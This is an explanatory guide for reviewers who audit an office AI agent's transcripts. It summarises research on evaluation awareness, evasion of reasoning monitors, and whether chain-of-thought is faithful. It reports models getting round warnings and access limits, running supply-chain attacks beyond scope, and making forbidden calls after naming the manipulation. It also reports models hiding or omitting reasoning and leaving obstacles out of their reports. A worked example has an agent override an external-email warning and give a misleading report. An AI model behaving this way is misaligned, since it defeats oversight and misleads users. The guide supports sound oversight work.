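A high score shows that a model can alter its reasoning when asked, not that it does so unasked, and nobody asked the company's office agent to disguise anything. Much of OpenAI's other evidence about Astra has the same limit, because it comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In at least one evaluation, however, Astra sometimes wrote disproportionately little after learning only that a monitor would read its reasoning.

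OpenAI also reports evidence in Astra's favour. It found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so work that requires written reasoning should still leave a visible trace. Astra also behaved better than its predecessor, Sol. When blocked by a warning or an access restriction, Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for Sol. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

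The flag counts are weaker evidence than they look because OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the reasoning, and the same system card shows that Astra's reasoning reveals less. The number of flags may have fallen partly because the monitor no longer recognised some misbehaviour. The critique *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* calls OpenAI's claims about concealed reasoning unjustified and describes some of the improved behaviour as a warning sign. The figures for blocked actions are stronger evidence because they depend on what the model did, but they may not hold in real use if the model recognised the test.

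### Does the text mention a test?

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a study of that test, called Respecting Warnings, in November 2026. They compared six models in the test with the same models in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. In the test, the models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, depending on the model. In real use, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

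These models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they think they are being tested. A possible explanation is that many of them misread the purpose of the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they identified the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of attempts where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick.

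The study matched tests to real cases only approximately, and six models are too few for general conclusions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use.

A reviewer who finds a remark about a test should therefore record what the model thought the test was for, because that may have affected its behaviour more than the suspicion of being tested. The reviewer should keep the run in the sample and report results separately for runs with and without such remarks. A remark about a simulation does not excuse a breach. The UK AI Security Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated, before going out of scope, that parts of the environment were simulated.

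Reviewers should also look for metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. A model that follows a rule because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if its reasoning takes no position on whether the task is a test. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations with a lot of metagaming like evaluations whose questions were in the model's training data.

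Searching for the word "test" will miss some reasoning about evaluation or oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that during the training of OpenAI's o3 model, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to oversight. Noticing this took extensive reading by hand. Plainer statements are easier to find. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a language model and a human agreed in 47 of 50 cases on whether a text showed any awareness of an evaluation. The language model was less reliable at judging whether the text showed awareness of the evaluation's intent, and the human rejected 4 of its 18 positive labels for this.

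### Why silence about a test proves little

Recognising a test is usually easy, so a model doesn't need to write about it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness that appears in the reasoning from awareness that doesn't, and reviews evidence for the unstated kind. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, can distinguish test-like from deployment-like situations. When researchers altered the activations associated with evaluation awareness, the model's behaviour changed, including its willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model may therefore act on evaluation awareness without mentioning it.

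Training can also change how often a model mentions a test. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, which tempts a model to falsify logs, an early version of o3 metagamed in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released model, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the released model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

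The rate can also go up. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that mentions of evaluation by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during the later stages of training, on one set of tests that closely resembled its training material.

So the runs without such remarks aren't a clean comparison group. When OpenAI looked only at replayed coding tasks in which neither model mentioned an evaluation, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That filter excludes runs where a model stated its awareness, but not runs where it was aware and didn't say so. In Apollo's own tests, Astra mentioned an evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded more cautiously that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

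The company's reviewers should record "no mention of a test" instead of "unaware". If they use both staged tasks and real office runs, they should compare the agent's behaviour in the two. They should also look for details that could reveal that a task is staged, since OpenAI reports that newer models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses and artificial data.

Reviewers need to repeat all these checks when the model changes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his review, reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, is better able to evade monitoring of its reasoning. If the company upgrades its office agent and the reviewers then find fewer suspicious motives, the new agent may be behaving better, or it may just be writing less about why it acts.

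## Reading a run: actions first, then reasoning

A reviewer who reads a transcript from top to bottom reads the agent's explanation for each tool call before the call itself. If the explanation is plausible, a breach can look like ordinary work. It is safer to judge the actions and write down that judgement before reading the reasoning. The reviewer can then see how the reasoning changed their judgement.

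Suppose a marketing employee at the invented company asks the office agent to send the spring event budget to Dana in the events team before noon. The agent finds the budget in the marketing folder and looks Dana up in the staff directory, which returns her name, her team, the word "contractor" and an email address at another company. When the agent tries to send the file, the mail tool returns a warning that the recipient is outside the company and requires the agent to confirm before sending. The agent reasons that Dana is in the events team and therefore a colleague, and that the mail system probably hasn't registered her new account yet. It confirms, and the message goes out. The agent writes in its final report, "I've sent the spring event budget to Dana in the events team."

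The agent is allowed to email only addresses inside the company, so this is a breach. The explanation is plausible, since new accounts sometimes trigger false warnings, but it conflicts with the directory entry the agent retrieved two calls earlier.

### Fixing the question and the codebook

Reviewers should agree on a specific question before they open any transcripts. They can answer "Did the agent email an address outside the company?" from the tool calls, but would each apply their own standard to "Did the agent behave well?" They also need a codebook, a written list that defines each feature they will look for and gives rules for borderline cases.

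The codebook needs a rule for whether failed attempts count. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models for forbidden tool calls and counted every attempt, including those that a control blocked. This measures what the agent tried to do. A company worried about leaked data also needs a separate entry for calls that succeeded. The budget run has two attempts and one success.

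Permission is harder to define. In simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If a codebook lists only "acted without permission", readers will disagree about whether that reply counts as permission.

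Readers should mark each feature as present, absent or impossible to tell, and leave no blanks. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute wished they had followed this rule. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked 773 transcripts of agents doing scientific tasks. The study's software required them to go through each transcript in order and give every step by the agent at least one mark, even if it was only "neutral".

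A codebook rarely works on the first try. In another part of the study, a language model did the labelling, and two experts revised its instructions over several rounds on 50 transcripts. Human reviewers' agreement with the labels rose from 89.3% to 95.7%. The company's reviewers could revise their codebook the same way on a few dozen runs, then leave those runs out of the sample.

### Reading the permissions

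For each run, the reader starts with the standing instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions, and notes in a line or two what the agent was allowed to do. For the budget run, the note might be: "The agent may email only inside addresses. The user names Dana but doesn't mention that she is external. Employees can't waive the rule."

Writing this down first stops readers from adjusting the rule to fit what the agent did. It also shows them when the instructions were unclear, in which case the fault may lie with whoever wrote them. To address this possibility, the UK AI Security Institute rewrote its instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear wording can't explain those runs.

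### Judging the actions alone

The reader now goes through the tool calls and their outputs with the stated reasoning, commentary and final report hidden. A short script can hide these texts if the harness stores them in separate fields. Text the agent wrote inside a tool call, such as an email body or a code comment, stays visible because it is part of the action.

The reader then writes down a verdict, how confident they are, and which steps support it. For the budget run, the entry could read, "This is a breach, and my confidence is high. The agent sent a file to an outside address. The directory had listed the recipient as a contractor, and the mail tool had shown a warning that the address was external. I can't tell whether the agent noticed either." The reader shouldn't edit this entry later, even if the agent's reasoning changes their mind.

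Some runs will still be unclear from the actions alone. When Astra asked for permission, got a reply and then attacked, its actions would fit a simple misunderstanding. Only the reasoning shows that, in some of these runs, Astra noted that the reply was probably automated and went ahead anyway.

### Checking the reasoning against the record

When the reader uncovers the reasoning, the most useful step is to check each factual claim in it against the tool output.

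| Claim in the agent's reasoning | What the record shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dana is in the events team | The directory lists her team as events | Supported |
| Dana is a colleague, so the email stays inside the company | The directory lists her as a contractor with an outside address | Contradicted |
| The mail system hasn't registered her new account | No output mentions a new account | Unsupported |

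This takes longer than reading for general sense, but it catches explanations that draw a wrong conclusion from true statements. Dana is in the events team, for example, and a reader in a hurry could easily confirm that and check no further.

Ríos-García and colleagues report a run in which an agent had to work out the structure of an unknown molecule. The agent simulated the spectrum of one candidate and compared it with the measured spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The agent wrote that this ruled out the candidate, but then submitted it as its answer, reasoning that simulations are approximate. An imprecise simulation doesn't explain the difference, because the number of hydrogen atoms follows from the candidate's structure.

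Sometimes the reasoning instead describes a harmless plan, and the agent then does something else. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well a human could spot dangerous intentions in a model's reasoning, but explicitly leaves these mismatches to separate tests. Readable reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent did what it planned.

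After this check, the reader records whether the reasoning changed nothing, added a finding, shifted their confidence or reversed the verdict. In the budget run, the verdict stays the same, but the reasoning adds the finding that the agent noticed the warning and dismissed it for a reason that the directory contradicts. Only reruns could settle whether the agent misread the directory entry or wanted to finish before noon.

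A reviewer can change a clean verdict to a suspected breach based on the reasoning alone, but should clear a breach only if something outside the reasoning, such as a tool output or an instruction, supports the agent's excuse. If the directory had listed an internal address for Dana and the mail tool had still given a warning, the agent's explanation would have had some support.

### Does the reasoning help a reader find violations?

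The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from using models as readers rather than people. An OpenAI evaluation published in December 2025, with 13 tests in 24 environments, found that a model's reasoning gave a monitor far more information than its outputs alone. Exame also mentions tests published at the machine-learning conference ICML in which the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions.

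The UK AI Security Institute got the opposite result when it had GPT-6.2 Astra read transcripts of simulated runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the transcripts when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

According to Exame, OpenAI's system card does not say how many transcripts this comparison covered. If both percentages come from the same transcripts and are rounded to whole numbers, there were at least 37 transcripts, with 7 missed from the actions alone and 19 missed with the reasoning. Even with only 37, chance would produce a gap this large at most about 3% of the time, if the transcripts were independent.

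The reported figures also cover only missed violations. A monitor that reads the reasoning might make up for its misses by raising fewer false alarms, but it would need to raise far fewer. OpenAI's score multiplies the share of violations caught by the share of clean runs cleared. The monitor with the reasoning scores at most 0.49, and only if it raises no false alarms. The monitor without the reasoning would score that low only if it wrongly flagged about 40% of clean runs.

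Nobody has explained why the monitor got worse. Astra's justifications may have misled it, or it may have missed the violation because the text was much longer. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots. That would matter less for a human reader, though a human could still be persuaded by a good excuse or get tired.

Whatever the cause, the two-pass protocol limits how much a monitor can miss. If the institute's monitor had judged the actions first, and a flag from either pass had counted, it would have missed at most the 19% it missed when it saw only the actions. The protocol also produces more false alarms, because mistaken flags from both passes add up.

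Human investigators have found reasoning very useful after an incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, led an inquiry into the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), he wrote that lacking the reasoning transcripts would have greatly hampered the investigation. But his team already knew that an attack had happened and wanted to find out how. The institute's monitor had to notice violations itself, and reasoning full of excuses is probably more of a hindrance for that task.

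The company's reviewers can measure how reading the reasoning affects their verdicts, because they recorded one verdict before reading it and one after. Suppose the reasoning changes the verdict in 9 of the 300 runs, 6 from clean to breach and 3 from breach to clean. The reviewers can often use access logs and mail records to check which verdict was right. If most of the changes were mistakes, they should rely on their first verdicts.

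### How well people follow reasoning text

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell how one thought led to the next and then to the action, and found that their accuracy was close to chance. A reader who feels able to follow these steps may therefore be mistaken.

The researchers took reasoning texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote while solving 15 school maths problems. To find out which sentences influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the later sentence again, with random variation switched off. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced it. They then showed people the original text with four earlier sentences marked and asked which one had influenced the later sentence. Only one answer was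 correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. As a hint, people also saw how the later sentence would begin if the influential one were deleted.

The 80 participants, all with a university degree, answered 50 questions each and got 29% right on average. The best scored 48%. People with a technical background did no better than others, and taking longer over a question didn't help. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

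One of the questions shows why the task was so hard. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to write about what to work out first. Another earlier sentence restated the problem, including the 60 metres, and was an obvious candidate, but deleting it presumably made no difference because the distance was still in the problem itself.

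The experiment measured what steers the next sentence, a narrower question than what makes an agent send an email. The maths problems were also so easy that the models solved all of them, and the participants weren't trained reviewers. Even given this result, people can still see from reasoning text that the agent mentioned a warning or named a folder.

It is still a reason to avoid notes that infer from the text what caused an action. A note on the budget run should say that the agent's stated reason for confirming the email was that it took Dana for a colleague. Readers will naturally write that this was why the agent confirmed it, but they can't know that from the text.

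### When the reasoning names the risk

When an agent writes that a request looks suspicious or that an action may be off limits, readers should look at the next tool call before deciding whether that is a good sign, because they are likely to assume it is.

Cartagena and Teixeira looked at 254 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made a forbidden call after a user tried to manipulate it. In 222 of them (87%), the model identified the attack in its reasoning and made the call anyway. One infrastructure task included a prompt to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security policies. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as a manipulation attempt and resolved to follow proper security practices. It then argued that the tools' own access controls could determine what the user was allowed to see, and requested four production secrets, including a database password. The controls blocked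 the requests, but the same calls would have succeeded in other tests that the researchers ran without such controls.

The UK AI Security Institute saw something similar in Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, for instance because it thought the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

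The researchers call the 87% approximate because an automated keyword search sorted the transcripts, and nobody measured how well its labels agreed with those of human readers. The figure also covers only runs that went wrong. With neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of the attempts to manipulate it. If its reasoning named the attack just as often in those runs, then naming the attack doesn't help predict whether the model will make a forbidden call.

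To find out whether it does, the company's codebook needs separate entries for whether the reasoning named a risk or a rule and for what the agent did afterwards. Readers have to fill in both for clean runs as well. A run in which the agent named the rule and broke it also calls for a different response from one in which the rule never came up. Repeating the rule in the instructions might help if it never came up, but is less likely to help if the agent has just cited it.

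### Comparing the final report with the record

The reviewer reads the final report last because it is the text that most users will read, and by then the reviewer knows what it should contain.

Recent models are known to leave things out of their reports. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's review, found both new models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had already dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over a related problem. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, quoted in Eastern Eye, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what it had done.

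An agent's final message can also sound like a refusal when the agent has already acted. Cartagena and Teixeira compared each model's last message with its earlier tool calls. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its last message in 266 runs, but it had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. This was rarer when the instructions stressed safety, but it still happened 219 times across the six models. Some of GPT-5.2's messages showed placeholders such as "[REDACTED]" for personal data while its tool calls contained the real social security numbers.

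Some of these refusals may have been sincere, if the agent looked at the data and only then decided not to pass it on. That would be better than a leak, but a reviewer who read only the last message would still have wrongly recorded that the agent did not access the data.

The reader should make two lists, one of the claims in the agent's report and one of the obstacles in the record, such as errors, warnings, refused access and missing data. Tool outputs or the state of the systems should support every claim, and the report should mention every obstacle that mattered to the user. In the budget run, both claims are true, since the agent did send the budget and Dana is in the events team. But the report leaves out the only obstacle, a warning about an outside address. This omission misleads the employee, who might have stopped the email or called Dana if the agent had mentioned the warning.

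The stated reasoning is more useful here than for most other questions, because the reader needs some sign that the agent noticed an obstacle before calling it "known". The agent discussed the warning in its reasoning, so it can't have overlooked it. If the reasoning had never mentioned the warning, the reader could note only that it appeared in the record and not in the report.

### Having a second reader label some runs

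All these judgements depend on who makes them, so a second reader should label some of the runs without seeing the first reader's labels. The reviewers should then report how often the two readers agree.

The simplest measure is the percentage of runs on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. If both readers mark nearly everything as clean, they will agree on most runs even if they pick their few breaches at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

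$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Kappa is 1 if the readers always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two readers label the same 60 runs and each marks 9 as a breach, 6 of them the same runs. They agree on those 6 and on 48 clean runs, so $p_o = 54/60 = 0.90$. Each marks 15% of the runs as a breach and 85% as clean, so

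$$p_e = 0.15^2 + 0.85^2 = 0.745 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.61$$

Now suppose each reader marks only 3 runs, with none in common. They still agree on 54 of the 60 runs, but kappa falls below zero.

| | Some breaches in common | No breaches in common |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers mark a breach | 6 | 0 |
| Only the first reader does | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second reader does | 3 | 3 |
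| Neither does | 48 | 54 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row gives prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), a variant of kappa. With two labels it equals $2p_o - 1$, so it is the same in both columns. Researchers use it because ordinary kappa can be very low when one label is rare, even if readers seldom disagree.

In a study by Ríos-García and colleagues, three experts checked the labels that a language model had given to steps, and to links between steps, in 25 of 626 transcripts. The experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of the labels, but kappa was only 0.067, while PABAK was 0.853. The paper attributes the low kappa to the experts judging almost all of the labels correct, and treats PABAK as the more informative figure.

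That is fair, but the detailed results are less reassuring. Two of the experts checked the same 542 step labels. One accepted 92.8% of them and the other 99.3%, so they rejected about 39 and 4. They disagreed on 7.9%, or about 43, which equals their combined rejections, so apparently they rejected none of the same labels. They agreed that most of the labels were right, but this gives no evidence that they could agree on which ones were wrong.

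The company's reviewers care about the rare label, so they should report all four counts from the table along with kappa. Anyone can then see whether the readers found the same breaches. For comparison, Cartagena and Teixeira cite a kappa of 0.478 between human annotators and the language model that judged safety in ToolEmu, an earlier agent benchmark.

The second reader should start from a blank form. The experts in the scientific-agent study saw the model's labels and decided whether to accept them, and people often accept a suggested label that they would not have chosen themselves. Agreement would probably have been lower if the experts had started from scratch.

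If the second reader gets a random sample of runs, it may contain too few breaches to measure agreement on them. For example, if 4% of runs contain a breach, 60 random runs will include only two or three. The reviewers could instead give the second reader every run that the first marked as a breach and a random selection of the others, in mixed order and without saying which is which. Kappa depends on how common breaches are, so the reviewers would have to weight the counts to match the full set of runs before calculating it.

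Even perfect agreement between readers wouldn't prove them right. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, at least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the 50 questions, far more than expected by chance. The shared answer was correct on only 40% of those questions. People can infer the same wrong explanation from a text, and a second reader who does so won't catch the first reader's mistake.

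Both readers should record two verdicts, one based on the actions alone and one after reading the reasoning. If they agree less after reading the reasoning, they are interpreting it differently, and the codebook needs clearer rules for how to read it. If they agree more, they should check the changed verdicts against the logs before treating this as an improvement, since both may have accepted the same excuse.

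## Whether stated reasoning names what caused a tool call

In the finance run, the agent said it opened the contracts file because end dates were missing, and didn't mention the note that had pointed to the file. If the note did influence the agent, its stated reasoning could fall short in several ways, which can overlap. The reasoning would be incomplete if the agent acted on both the note and the missing dates but wrote down only the dates. It would be after the fact if the agent had chosen the file before writing anything. It would be causally idle if the agent would have opened the file whatever it had written. The difference matters to a reviewer because incomplete reasoning still shows part of what led to the choice, while causally idle reasoning may describe the choice correctly but didn't affect it.

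Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately introduce an influence on the model and check whether its stated reasoning mentions it. More recently, researchers have also looked at a model's internal activations just before it calls a tool.

### How a hint experiment works

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say A. The researcher then asks the question again with a hint that points to another option, for example a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint counts as used, and the researcher checks whether the model mentioned it in its reasoning. If the model stays with A or moves to B, the case drops out, because there is no influence to mention. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use this design and pick the hinted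 option at random from those the model didn't choose. The result is a simple fraction:

$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

If a model switches its answer after seeing a hint, that doesn't prove the hint caused the switch, because models also change their answers by chance. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without any hint. It got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints that gave the right answer, those 16 changes would have looked like uses of the hint. A model can't be expected to mention a hint it didn't use.

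Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 60 questions and mentions the hint on 20 of them, a mention rate of 33%. If reruns without the hint show that 15 of the switches would have happened anyway, the hint caused only about 45. The mention rate for those 45 is 44% if they include all 20 mentions.

When the hint changed the answer but the reasoning omits it, the reasoning is incomplete. The rest of the text may still be accurate, since the model may have weighed the facts it wrote about along with the hint.

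### How often models mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before developers trained models specifically to reason at length. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that they planted patterns in the order of the answers or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

In April 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length doesn't show that an explanation is complete. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the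 models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exame reports that they often made up false justifications instead.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, and the hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. The mention rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

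These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In Young's study, DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 74.8% of cases, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Part of the difference may come from how the studies decided what counts as a mention. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, which is probably not enough to explain the whole 36-point gap. Reviewers therefore can't apply a published rate for one model to their own agent.

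How often a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. The models Young tested were least likely to mention hints that worked through consistency (35.5%) or through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user (53.9%). Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An agent's reasoning may therefore tend to leave out notes that help it find the right file.

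A model's final answer tends to reveal even less than its reasoning. Young used a keyword search and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. This method is crude, since the word "professor" can appear in a text without the model admitting any influence, but the gap is another reason not to rely on an agent's final report.

### When the influence comes from a tool output

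In all these experiments the hint was in the prompt, but the note in the finance run reached the agent through a tool output. There is good evidence that models disclose influences from tool outputs less often than influences from the prompt.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on tasks in which they could tailor their answers to a user's views. One task concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Information about the user's politics came from either the user's message or a tool output with identical text. The text was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer them.

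Gema and colleagues used a stricter standard than most hint experiments. A model had to state in its reasoning that it would tailor its answer to the user's views, and just mentioning those views didn't count. Every model disclosed this less often when the views came from a tool than when they came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also disclosed it less often when it had to infer the views from raw material.

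The mention rate alone doesn't show how often an undisclosed influence occurs, because that also depends on how often models follow the cue. Gema and colleagues therefore calculate

$$\text{undisclosed influence} = \text{share of answers that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{disclosure rate})$$

If half of the answers follow the cue and 40% of those include a disclosure, 30% of all answers follow the cue without disclosure. The share of answers that follow the cue without disclosure was also higher for tool outputs on all 15 models.

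Asking models to be more open helped only a little. Instructing models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15, but for some of them mainly because they disclosed less of what the user had told them. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

The comparison between the two routes is more reliable than the rates. With a second judging model, disclosure rates were higher for every model, but the main findings held. Some answers may have matched the user's views by chance, since each task had only two sides, but that should affect both routes about equally. A more important limitation is that the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and had the model continue from the tool's output. They measured what the model then told the user, not which tool it would have called next.

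Even so, for each out-of-scope call, the company's reviewers should list everything in the earlier tool outputs that could have prompted the call, whether or not the agent mentioned it.

### Can reasoning reflect a hint without naming it?

In the finance run, the agent wrote that finance should have the end dates. It may have got that idea from the note. If so, the note influenced the reasoning, but a hint experiment would still have marked the reasoning as unfaithful because the agent never mentioned the note.

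Zaman and Srivastava argue that such tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, and any short account of it has to leave things out. To test this, they applied other measures of faithfulness to reasoning that failed the hint test in three small open models.

One measure replaces the whole reasoning text with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the text mattered. The answer changed for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for up to 60% in one. In the remaining cases the model gave the same answer without its reasoning, so the text doesn't seem to have affected the answer much.

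A different measure alters the model's weights so that it "unlearns" one step of the reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the texts that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. But the measure applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. It can show that the text describes knowledge the model relies on, but not that writing the text affected the answer.

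Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning many times to see whether it would eventually mention the hint. For the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. They take this to suggest that the model often uses the hint even when its reasoning doesn't mention it.

A model could reach about 90% even if it mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts, because the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. Zaman and Srivastava reply that a chance effect should show up for every kind of hint, but the rate hardly rose for hints in metadata or in visual marks. The rate would also hardly rise if models almost never mentioned those hints. A reviewer has only one transcript of the run, so the relevant rate is the one for a single attempt.

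Their most useful evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the reasoning the model wrote without the hint and $c_h$ the reasoning it wrote with it. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, then averaged over questions

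$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint from the question but keep the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original question and the original reasoning. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises that probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If leaving the hint out but using the reasoning written after seeing it raises the probability from 10% to 45%, the indirect effect is 35 points.

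For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although a judging model had found no mention of the hint in the reasoning. The direct effect was generally larger for hints in metadata, which simply give the answer, and the indirect effect was larger for visual marks. However, in Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

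The judge that sorted the reasoning texts was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones, though it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. If those figures describe the same sample, about one in eight of the texts it classified as not mentioning the hint did mention it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their two other faithfulness tests on texts without any of the hint's words and got the same findings, but they don't report such a check for the mediation analysis.

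An indirect effect shows that the reasoning text influenced the answer, but the model may still have chosen that answer before writing the text. Reasoning often ends by stating the answer, and a text that concludes "so it must be C" will make C more likely even if the model had already chosen C.

### Complicated influences are easier to see

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking why a model's reasoning would mention a given factor at all. A model may have to write down the intermediate results of a hard step, but it doesn't need to repeat a hint that gives the answer.

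METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) also starts from this point, treating reasoning as a scratchpad rather than a report. METR gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial, while others required a calculation or a puzzle. METR then looked at 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't have used the clue without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked the clue out.

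METR's standard was looser than the usual one. In one of its made-up examples, the clue is the expression 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. Its account of the source is false, but a reader can see the whole calculation and would know that something was wrong.

That may be enough for monitoring. METR gave another model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the first model had solved the problem honestly. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and cleared 96.2% of those without. It caught 99% even when the clue was trivial, probably because reasoning looks odd when it reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it.

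An office agent's tool calls may be much harder to judge. METR's runs with and without clues used different prompts and problems of different difficulty, which could have made detection easier. METR also had to push the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them. METR warns that simple behaviour, such as letting a job applicant's ethnicity influence a decision, may leave no trace in the reasoning.

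Opening a file because a note points to it is simple in this sense. If the agent had instead combined details from six documents to work out where finance kept its password, METR's findings would give reviewers much more reason to expect signs of that work in its stated reasoning.

### Predicting a tool call before the model reasons

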